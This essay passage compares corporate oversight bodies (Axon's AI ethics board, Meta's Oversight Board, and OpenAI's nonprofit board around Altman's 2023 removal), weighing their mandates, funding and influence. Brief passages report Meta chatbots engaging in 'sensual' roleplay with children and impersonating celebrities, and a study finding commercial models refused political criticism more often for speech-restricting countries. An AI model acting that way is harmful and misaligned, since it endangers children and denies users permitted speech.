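Google's internal messages from the first four days of April 2019 would help distinguish between these explanations. The mandate mattered if executives considered removing only James and concluded that the council had no task worth defending, but it probably didn't if they expected staff to reject any council that had included her. Interviews with people who signed could establish whether they knew how little power the council had, and whether knowing about the face recognition policy would have changed their minds. Comparing Google with other companies would help even more, particularly if the comparison included a board with detailed published terms and an equally divisive member.

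## Axon's AI Ethics Board and the Taser drone, 2018–2022

Axon gave its AI Ethics Board published operating principles, paid its members and worked with them for four years, far more than Google did for its external council, ATEAC. Nine of the board's twelve members still resigned together in June 2022 over a public announcement, a subject the principles did not mention.

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and evidence software to police. The company changed its name from Taser in 2017 and says more than 95% of American state and local police agencies use its technology, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A Taser fires barbed probes that deliver an electric shock and make the target's muscles contract.

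### The board's terms

Axon set up the board in 2018 with experts in AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Its job was to advise the company on AI-powered policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Members could take $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. The Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University's law school, ran the agenda, and its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

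Members signed non-disclosure agreements that stopped them discussing products in development, but they could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* reported that Jeremy Gillula, one of the first members, said that as far as he knew the board couldn't force Axon to do anything and that its power was "the ability to speak". Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited had declined to join, some because of the non-disclosure agreements.

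In the operating principles, Axon made six commitments to the board. Most were about information, such as the data behind an algorithm and the steps Axon had taken against bias. The first was about when Axon would involve the board. When Axon was "considering a new AI application or police technology" with substantial ethical risks, it would give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons. It would also discuss new products with the board "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns". Axon did not promise to follow the board's advice, and the principles did not cover press announcements or new markets.

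In 2019 the members called Axon "fastidious" about keeping these commitments and said it had never refused them information. They complained mainly about timing. In one case they had learned of a product's development shortly before the meeting scheduled to discuss it. Axon responded by fitting the meetings to its development schedule and sending briefings in advance.

### Face recognition

The board's first big subject was face recognition on body cameras. Members considered three possible uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a most-wanted list. They found problems with all three. For example, they doubted that asking for the driver's consent was an adequate safeguard, because people may not feel free to refuse a police officer. A false match against a most-wanted list could prime an officer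 for a hostile encounter with an innocent person.

The board concluded that face matching technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras and worked less well on people of colour, women and young people. Members wrote that claims of 99% accuracy meant little unless the seller specified the conditions, such as lighting, distance and whether the camera was moving. They asked Axon to commit not to develop any face matching products, either for cameras or for its evidence software.

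Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, made a slightly narrower commitment. In a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, he said Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* describes a broader promise not to develop face matching products given the state of the technology.

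Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, so it gave up only a possible future product. That makes it hard to tell how far the decision went against the company's wishes. Still, Smith later wrote that police agencies had wanted the technology, so the concession was more valuable than any that DeepMind's health panel won.

In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the departing members credited the board with other changes at Axon. The company had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, promoted legislation on licence plate readers and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The members had stayed on the board even though Axon had rejected some of its advice.

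### The vote on the drone pilot

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the former members' account of the year of deliberation that followed. With Axon's agreement, the board considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was against an armed person too far away for an officer's Taser to reach. Tasers reach 25 feet at most, so officers often use a gun at longer distances. A drone could carry the Taser closer and might save the person's life.

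The board first designed a pilot for this use. A human would make every decision to fire, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Officers would have to be at the scene, local legislators would have to authorise the programme, and the police would publish a report on each use. The members then voted on whether Axon should run the pilot if it adopted all of these safeguards.

The board voted eight to four against a trial of the Taser drone in a few cities. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify one, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police departments would enforce the rules, since officers already misused ordinary Tasers despite policies against it.

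Research on Tasers didn't settle the argument. A literature review that Axon had paid for found only three studies that tried to measure whether Tasers changed how often police used force. In Chicago, overall use of force rose 10% after officers received Tasers and gun use didn't fall, although incidents fell once Axon changed its training materials. A British study found a 23% increase, but the officers who carried Tasers may have been more aggressive to begin with. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of some more serious force, but only in a training exercise where they faced no danger.

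Much of the majority's argument concerned which agencies Axon might sell to later. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. A successful pilot could lead to sales to agencies much less careful than those in the trial. The board's decision about risk therefore depended partly on a forecast of Axon's sales strategy.

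Members had been so firm about the safeguards partly because they knew Axon might go ahead anyway. Axon had agreed to let them publish a full report, and they were starting to write it.

### The announcement and the resignations

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Late the following Tuesday night, Friedman called an emergency Zoom meeting of the board, according to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Axon had told the members that it was about to announce a plan for armed drones in schools. Friedman told The Markup that he "begged" Smith not to do so without consulting the board.

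Axon (2022) announced on June 2 that it had "formally begun development" of a Taser drone as part of a long-term plan to stop mass shootings. Remote operators would fly drones installed in schools and other buildings to incapacitate a gunman within 60 seconds. Networks of security cameras, monitored by people and AI, would help detect the threat. Axon expected a working demonstration in 2023 and a full system in 2024.

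The plan went well beyond the pilot. The board had considered police officers using a drone at the scene in place of a gun, and had discussed school shootings only briefly. It had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. In its first response, reprinted by UAS Vision, the board called the plan a "notable expansion" of what it had discussed and said the surveillance was "wholly new to us".

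Axon disclosed in its press release that a majority of the board had advised it not to proceed, but left out the count. It asked the board to "re-engage" in light of the shootings. *Axon halts Taser drone work* (Dastin and Dave, 2022) reported that by Sunday, June 5, members were preparing to leave and Axon said it was halting work on the drone. Nine members published their resignation statement the next day.

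Board members wrote that they had always understood they were "advisory only", but that they could not accept Axon "rushing ahead" with armed drones and surveillance while its board was urging it to slow down. They also accused the company of bypassing its commitment to consult them, and wrote that many of them saw the drone announcement as "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and an earlier shooting in Buffalo.

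Police Magazine reported that the board had 13 members, but the former members put the number at 12, which matches the vote of eight to four. Only eight people had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for it. Opposition to Taser drones in general therefore can't explain all the resignations. Surveillance in schools and Axon's treatment of the board must account for the rest, but the statement gives both reasons without ranking them.

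### Smith's defence

Smith said he went public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reports that Smith meant the announcement to "initiate a conversation". He conceded that his company's passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly". He also thought it unfortunate that board members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

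This argument has some merit. Twelve advisers bound by non-disclosure agreements could not stand in for the public, and the board itself had told Axon in 2019 to engage more with the public and to treat communities as its real customers. Axon announced the drone about two years before it could be ready, which gave people plenty of time to object. They objected at once, and Axon paused the project within three days. Smith had also described the idea openly in a 2019 book.

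But Axon had also announced a timetable, a partner for the cameras and another for the piloting system, and had invited more companies to apply, so it was doing more than raising a topic for debate. The long timetable also weakens the case for hurrying. Friedman asked, "What's the emergency?", since Axon would not have anything ready for a couple of years. Taking a few more weeks with the board would have delayed the public conversation slightly, with almost no effect on when the drone was ready. In Friedman's view, Smith's public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board".

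### What Axon had promised

In principles published in 2019, Axon promised to discuss a product with the board before launching it. Axon had no product to launch when it announced the Taser drone in June 2022. Friedman and colleagues call the announcement a breach of Axon's promise to consult the board before "such announcements or decisions", but the 2019 principles don't quite promise that.

The promise about technology that Axon was "considering" fits better. Members could argue that drones in schools, connected to surveillance cameras, were a new application they had never had a chance to discuss. Axon could reply that the board had spent more than a year on Taser drones, had chosen to set other uses aside, and was now invited to continue. The principles don't specify whether a new use for a familiar device, with new customers and new cameras, counts as a new application.

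The board had an accepted role in reviewing products but no agreed role in deciding whether to announce a new line of business. Although choosing schools as a market and setting a delivery date were strategy decisions, they also affected the risks the board was there to consider, because Axon publicly committed itself to a use the board had never evaluated. Axon's announcement included safeguards, such as trained human operators and a full audit trail, but the board had not had time to review the plan or propose safeguards specific to schools.

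Ambiguity explains more of this breakdown than of the failures at DeepMind and Google. The members of Axon's board knew their mandate was weak and had put up with Axon rejecting their advice, but this time they and the company disagreed about whether it had to consult them first. If Axon had consulted the board for a month and then announced the same plan over its objections, some of the nine members who resigned might well have stayed, although others probably would have left over surveillance in schools.

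A clearer promise might not have stopped Smith. He knew before June 2 that board members strongly objected, and they could not make him wait. But an explicit rule against announcing a product before the board had reviewed it would have made the breach obvious, and might have given someone at Axon grounds to argue for a delay.

The members' real leverage was their freedom to resign and to speak publicly. Axon pressed on after they voted against a much smaller version of the drone, but paused the project when they threatened to resign. Axon's announcement of its plans also freed them to discuss publicly what it had disclosed, and their January 2023 report set out the arguments on both sides of the vote.

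### The successor council

Despite the pause, Axon was promoting armed drones again at its TASERCON conference by January 2023, according to the Policing Project. That July, it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon estimated that police could have used a Taser drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

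In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement for the board, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. The council advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls it independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. A year after the council launched, Axon's website had no public reports from it and no operating principles. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, complained that Smith still had not committed to heeding the council's advice.

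This wording removes the old dispute because Axon promises less. If Axon decides which few products the council sees, it can leave out a contentious one without breaking any published commitment. The Markup asked whether the council was advising on the armed drone programme, and Axon did not answer directly.

In December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon was resuming its evaluation of face recognition, which it had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready. The next day, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras with up to 50 officers. The police had flagged 6,341 people, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The Associated Press reported, in an article carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Friedman worried Axon was moving ahead without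 enough public debate, testing or expert vetting.

It is unclear whether Axon consulted the new council about the trial. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes the trial as a limited test of whether the technology works. Even the old board's right to discuss a product before launch might not have covered such a test, but its right to discuss technology under consideration almost certainly would have. The old board had also planned to return to face recognition once the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders.

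## Meta's Oversight Board, 2020–2026

Unlike Google and Axon, which never promised to obey their advisers, Meta has to obey some of its Oversight Board's decisions. The board has published more than 200 rulings on whether a Facebook post must be removed or restored, and Meta complies with them. The board's advice on the rules that govern posts is not binding, and most of Meta's other decisions never reach the board.

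Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018, after two scandals. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained personal data from millions of accounts without consent, and hate speech on Facebook had contributed to atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted a kind of "supreme court" for difficult posts. When Facebook finished the board's charter in September 2019, he promised that rulings would be binding even if he disagreed, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). The board chose its first cases in October 2020.

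### The trust and the members

Meta pays for the board through a trust. It announced a first contribution of $130 million in 2019 and later committed another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. Meta can't take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on funding and running the board. The trust also owns a limited liability company that employs the board's director and staff, according to the Oversight Board's *HOW WE ARE GOVERNED*. The six trustees include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. They have no say in who sits on Meta's board of directors, unlike the trustees Anthropic later appointed, who have a say in who sits on Anthropic's.

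Members serve fixed terms, and Meta can't fire them. Current and former Meta employees can't join, and neither can employees' spouses, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Facts*. However, Facebook picked four co-chairs in 2020 and then chose the other initial members with them. The board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

These protections are much stronger than those of the earlier bodies, because Meta cannot dismiss members or recover its money after an unwelcome ruling. But the trust holds only what Meta has already paid, usually for a few years at a time. Members who want the board to continue still need the company's goodwill when it decides on the next payment.

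### Binding rulings and optional advice

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can appeal to the board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board selects a small number of these cases. According to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), board members then examine whether Meta's decision fits its policies, its values and its human rights commitments. The board's ruling on the post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law.

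In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the board, compares the board's work to judicial review, with Meta's content rules in the role of statutes. Members check whether Meta applied its rule correctly, and then whether the rule is compatible with international human rights law. If it isn't, the board can recommend changing it. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but can reject the recommendation.

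The scope of the board's binding power is unusually clear because it applies when Meta has left up or removed a particular post and the board has accepted the case. The board's standard is also harder for the company to manipulate than Google's AI Principles were, because Meta can rewrite its content rules but not human rights law.

The board has no comparable power over the algorithms that determine what people see, Meta's advertising business or the design of its products. It can raise these subjects in recommendations, and it says it has improved "a limited number" of products this way. Advocacy groups objected to this narrow scope before the board had heard a case. In July 2020, a coalition urged the board's American members to resign unless they received power to act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial, according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter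 Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020).

This division roughly follows Meta's commercial interests. Restoring one post usually costs the company nothing, but changing a rule can mean retraining moderators, removing popular material or angering a government. A rule change is therefore partly a strategy decision, and Meta kept the power to make it.

In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a single video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had wanted to leave it up. Yoshino recalled that members feared Hun Sen would expel Facebook or shut down the country's internet, but the company obeyed. Of the decisions examined so far, this is the clearest example of an oversight body prevailing over a company's wishes. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts, but this was only advice, and Meta declined.

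### How much advice Meta takes

The board had made 317 recommendations by December 2025, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year review from the same month, reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the board's recommendations. In September 2026, the board's website still listed 60% of more than 250 recommendations as "implemented or in progress". The website's figures are probably out of date, since its total is smaller.

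Both percentages come from the board. Its data team asks Meta for proof and assesses for itself whether the company has kept its promises, which is better than relying on Meta's word. However, the team works for an organisation that benefits from a high score. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* describes the 75% more cautiously, as the share of recommendations that led Meta to agree to "at least some changes".

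A percentage also counts a new notification and a major policy change equally. Some examples from the five-year review give a better idea of what Meta accepts:

| The board's recommendation | Meta's response | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow an Iranian protest slogan meaning "down with Khamenei" | Allowed it during the protests | 29% more Instagram posts with the slogan, across the same pages, groups and accounts |
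| Stop automatically removing the Arabic word "shaheed" ("martyr") near the name of a banned person or group | Adopted most of the recommendations | 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among those with over 50,000 views |
| Find alternatives to account penalties | Offered a short course to users after a first, less serious violation | Nearly 3 million users started it within three months, and most finished |
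| Let users explain their post when they appeal | Added the option | 80% of those appealing hate-speech removals in February 2024 used it |
| Publish the data behind accuracy checks on the violence policy | Has not provided the data | None |
| List all exceptions to the content rules in one place | Still studying the idea in 2025 | None |

The results are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the increases may have other causes. For instance, Iranians may have posted the slogan more often because the protests grew. Still, the changes affected millions of people, and no single ruling could have achieved them. Meta was more reluctant to publish information that would let outsiders check its accuracy.

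Yoshino said that "under kind of truth serum" he would rate the recommendations above the rulings. Many rulings correct obvious mistakes that Meta is happy to reverse. In one case, three moderators left up a video of men in Nigeria being beaten for allegedly being gay, although it broke four of Meta's rules. The board had the video removed, but its advice about training and enforcement could affect many more posts.

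### Donald Trump's suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and then asked the Oversight Board to review the decision. On May 5 the board agreed that he had broken the rules by praising the rioters. But it also found that an indefinite suspension was against the rules, and told Facebook to reconsider the penalty.

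The board left the penalty to Facebook, giving it six months to set a time limit on the ban or come up with a policy that justified something else. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, one member told Fox News that the company's internal rules were a shambles.

Platformer said the board had "punted", and the criticism has some force. Facebook had asked a direct question about the most famous account it had ever suspended, and the board sent the hardest part back to the company. People could reasonably wonder what the board was for if it wouldn't decide this case.

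But a permanent ban from the board would have had the same flaw as Facebook's indefinite one, because neither had a basis in a published rule. Under the division of power Meta had chosen, writing that rule was Meta's job. The board could issue a binding ruling on whether the existing penalty was valid, and it did. By refusing to go further, it also prevented Facebook from handing it a politically dangerous decision and then blaming it for the result.

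Facebook met the deadline in June 2021, when it set Trump's suspension at two years and published penalties for public figures who encourage unrest. Some people who knew Zuckerberg had expected him to let the deadline pass, according to a Vanity Fair report that the Columbia Journalism Review summarised. The ruling forced Meta to write a rule, but Meta alone decided what the rule would be. The board's advice in the case also led Meta to create a crisis protocol, which it adopted in August 2022. In January 2023 Meta announced that Trump could return.

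### Cross-check

The Trump case also showed how much the board depends on Meta for information. Facebook ran a programme called cross-check, which gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before moderators could remove them. The company didn't mention cross-check when it referred Trump's case, and disclosed it only after the board asked whether his accounts had gone through ordinary moderation.

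Later in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents describing how the programme worked. The board publicly complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming and began an inquiry. Meta then admitted that "a lack of governance" had allowed some users to escape enforcement. Posts that broke the rules had stayed up for days during the extra reviews, when most people were likely to see them, and some had stayed up for weeks or months because of backlogs.

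The board made 32 recommendations, covering who should qualify for extra review, how quickly it should happen and what the public should know. Meta changed how it compiles and audits the list of protected users. If the figures Meta gave the board are right, the time to a final decision also fell by 96% for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, compared with the previous six months.

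Ambiguity doesn't explain the original problem very well, because the board was entitled to ask questions about any case it had accepted. It couldn't ask about the programme because it had never heard of it. Haugen supplied information that Meta had withheld, and the board used it to make detailed demands that the company had to answer in public. Without the leak, the board might have gone on judging posts by powerful users for years without knowing why those posts had stayed up.

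The board's inquiry into Meta's cross-check programme also went beyond individual posts. Meta had business reasons to avoid offending prominent users, and under cross-check it put those reasons ahead of treating users equally. The board could describe this conflict and propose safeguards, but it couldn't order Meta to end the programme.

### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States and relax its hate-speech rules. The company removed protections for immigrants and LGBTQ users, and it would act on many types of rule-breaking posts only if someone reported them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Zuckerberg reportedly led the change himself after meeting President-elect Trump.

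Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policy changes, but Engadget reported that it did not consult the board before announcing changes to its fact-checking. Platformer wrote that the announcement had "blindsided" the board. Even so, the board's first statement welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach.

A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups urged the members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The coalition argued that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", but the members stayed. Axon had paused its Taser drone when its board threatened to leave, but resignations would probably have put less pressure on Meta, which had just publicly made peace with the incoming president. Members who resigned would also have lost their power over individual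 posts.

The board was tougher in April, when it criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not disclosing any prior review of their effect on human rights, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. Along with a group of rulings, it made 17 recommendations, including that Meta study how well Community Notes works and publish the findings every six months. Community Notes, which replaced the fact-checkers, lets users write and rate corrections to posts.

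A divided board let Meta leave up two closely watched posts about transgender people, but it ordered the removal of posts containing racist slurs. The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives* reported that Meta welcomed the decisions that left posts up or restored them but did not address those that required removal.

Meta controlled content policy and had never agreed to consult the board before changing it, so it had not broken their written agreement. At Axon, by contrast, the two sides disagreed about what a promise to consult covered. The confusion about the Meta board's role was mostly among outsiders, and Zuckerberg had encouraged it. He had once said that Facebook shouldn't make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own, which suggests a much broader role for the board than ruling on selected posts.

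Meta's January 2025 change to its content rules is better evidence that the board's mandate was weak than that it was unclear. A clearer charter would have changed little unless it also required Meta to wait for the board's advice. Even a short wait might have mattered, because the board could have published its human rights objections before moderators started applying the new rules.

### AI-made images and video

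The board's first work on AI concerned content that users posted. In 2024 it considered an altered video of President Biden and recommended that Meta label manipulated media more widely. Yoshino said that Meta, "kind of shockingly", had not been doing this until the board pointed it out. Meta now adds "AI info" labels to many AI-made or AI-altered images, videos and audio clips.

Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. People clicked for more information on about 6 million of the Facebook items (roughly 2%) and 13 million of the Instagram items (roughly 4%). A label could also help someone who reads it without clicking. The figures measure how widely Meta used the labels, but they are little evidence of whether the labels stopped anyone from being fooled.

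In September 2026, the board called Meta's policies on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize reported AI content (Bell, 2026). It also urged stronger protection against AI-made images that harass private individuals.

One of that month's rulings concerned a deepfake about immigration that impersonated a local politician in Britain. Meta had left the video on Facebook, but the board overturned that decision because the video contained hate speech against refugees, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. Meta's existing ban on hate speech gave the board a reason to order its removal. The board would find it harder to order the removal of a convincing fake with nothing hateful in it, and would have to persuade Meta to improve its deepfake rules.

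The board has less control over Meta's own AI products. It describes its work as reviewing decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which doesn't cover which models Meta releases or how its chatbots behave. In 2025 reporters revealed that Meta's policies had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. They also reported that chatbots built by users had impersonated celebrities without their permission and made sexual advances. Platformer criticised the board for not responding publicly to these reports, or to others about scam advertising and child safety research. Meta disputes many of the claims.

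The board had no power to order a change to the chatbots, but it could have commented on them. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, told Platformer he agreed there was "a lot more room" to speak about wider issues. He thought the comparison with a court had held members back, because courts wait for cases and don't issue statements when a company behaves badly. If he's right, members had made their role narrower than their mandate required.

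Meta is also using AI for more of its moderation and plans to rely on fewer human moderators. The board saw potential benefits, such as fewer mistaken removals and better coverage of languages that Meta has neglected. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* asked for more data, published assessments and independent oversight during the change. A new moderation model could affect more posts in a day than the board has ruled on in its history, but the board has only an advisory role in how Meta builds it.

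### Funding and scope in 2026

The board spent the first half of 2026 negotiating over its survival. Meta had told members that it might stop funding the board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Meta had already cut the budget significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts for the next two years, and staff expected more layoffs. The company was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. In April, Engadget reported that Meta had paid only half of a reduced contribution for 2028.

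In May Meta agreed to contribute another $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Carozza wrote in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING* that the money secured the board's operations through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations. The amount is small next to the earlier $280 million, although it may cover only the part of 2028 that Meta had not yet funded. Meta has made no public commitment beyond 2028.

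The board's scope has grown while its budget has shrunk. At first it reviewed only posts that Meta had removed. It later added posts that Meta had left up, warning screens, and a third platform, Threads. In 2026 it began a pilot that lets it review decisions against whole accounts, which are a common source of complaints. By June it was raising "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

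Members have also become more willing to speak outside their cases. In September the co-chairs responded publicly to Meta's plan to test Community Notes in parts of Latin America. In October they issued a statement about Meta's handling of content about Brazil's elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement against Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected political suppression. A statement can't force Meta to act, but the co-chairs can issue one while an election is still going on, whereas a full ruling can take months.

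The board would also like to advise other AI companies, and some have privately shown interest. But Meta would first have to approve changes to the legal documents that govern the board, and it had not done so by April 2026. Meta had readily approved an earlier change that allowed the trust to fund a body that resolves content disputes in Europe. Work for AI companies is harder for Meta to accept, because board members have received confidential briefings about Meta's systems and the new clients could be its competitors.

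Meanwhile, the board has been studying other companies' models without any authority over them. In July it published tests of ten commercial models from six providers. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. On October 1 the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

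### A check or a shield

Legal scholars disagree about how much the board's binding power matters. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) describes the board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". Its rulings look like court judgments and have real-world effects, but Douek points out that they "technically bind no one". The board has no formal legal authority, and no state asked it to interpret human rights law. On this view, Meta follows the rulings as a matter of policy and could change that policy.

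Meta has so far kept its promise to follow the board's rulings, even when doing so carried a risk, as in Cambodia. The board publishes its rulings, so any breach would be public and would embarrass Meta. This is a form of enforcement, but it works only while Meta cares about the embarrassment.

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who followed the board's creation from inside Facebook, thinks Meta used to care more about it. She told Platformer that in 2020, when technology companies felt vulnerable to American regulators, Zuckerberg believed the board was both the right thing to do and in his interest. Platformer argues that he saw it as protection against regulation and needed it less once Trump was willing to take Meta's side. The smaller budget and slower referrals fit that account, but Meta was also cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure.

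In late 2025 Klonick gave the board a reluctant C. She thought its dependence on Meta's money made members less willing to push back, since for many of them the job was "a very nice paycheck". She was still glad it existed. Before the board, people harmed by Facebook's decisions had to hope they knew someone at the company, and now civil society groups had a public place to bring complaints.

Before joining, Yoshino repeatedly asked whether the board's decisions were binding because he didn't want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta". He now says he has seen no evidence that the board delayed the European Union's Digital Services Act or any other attempt to regulate social media. He thinks the board should be compared with having no board at all, and that its members' "keyhole" view into Meta is more than any other outsider has.

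The European example is good evidence against the claim that the board stops regulation everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law and it is hard to know what lawmakers would have done without the board. Yoshino also has an obvious interest in defending the board. He is more persuasive when he ranks its recommendations above its rulings, because that plays down the power the board advertises most.

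The board's defenders and critics both see value in its work beyond individual decisions. Carozza has called it "a little bit of a fiction" that individual decisions are very meaningful, and says they matter mainly when the board connects them to wider problems. By August 2026, Klonick was surprised by how valuable the board's recommendations had become. She said senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill the board now appreciated it, partly because it did difficult thinking for the policy team.

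That change of heart has two possible explanations. The board may have convinced Meta's managers that its advice leads to better rules, or they may have grown comfortable with the board because they can adopt its useful suggestions and ignore the rest. The record on recommendations partly supports both. Meta made costly changes to cross-check and to its appeals, but it withheld data on its own accuracy and rewrote its hate-speech rules without consulting the board.

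Other companies have had little reason to copy the model. TikTok and several others considered it, according to Klonick, but decided that their reputations weren't bad enough to need it. Yoshino said some companies he approached told him they already read the board's published opinions for free. He expects AI companies to hold back until they face a crisis as serious as the one that produced the board. He said that if the board were starting today, he would want several companies to pay for it so that it didn't depend on Meta alone.

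## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the removal of Sam Altman, 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the company's chief executive. It had more legal power than any other body examined so far, including Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta about a single post. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. None of the other bodies had a decision reversed so completely.

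The fullest evidence about the dispute comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to enrich insiders. Several people who took part in the removal gave sworn evidence, but most had something at stake. Two were directors who had lost their seats, one now ran a rival AI company, and another worked for Musk and had four children with him. Their accounts are most useful where they agree, or where a witness admits something against their own interest.

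### A board above the company

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2017 they spent weeks discussing how to pay for the computing power this would take but could not agree on a plan, according to Local News Matters (2026). Elon Musk left the board in February 2018. The following year OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment but capped investors' profits, and the nonprofit controlled it. Microsoft, which supplied much of the money and computing power, held a minority stake and had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

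The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to the investors, so they could slow a product down without having to show that the delay served stockholders. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about an arrangement "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

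The directors could also act fast. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or advance warning, and the board could dismiss the chief executive. The board began 2023 with nine directors, so a majority was five. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd resigned during the year, which left six directors and reduced the majority to four. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. They needed one more vote, and Sutskever provided it.

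### What the directors lacked

OpenAI had no published list of grounds for dismissing its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors customarily oversee its officers without managing the organisation themselves, and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. People at OpenAI could disagree sharply about what that rule required. Altman could say that ChatGPT had advanced the mission by bringing in money for research, while a director could say that launching it without telling the board had set the mission back.

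Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had said the same on a podcast in 2024, as Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reported. Zilis, a director at the time, supported her account, saying the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

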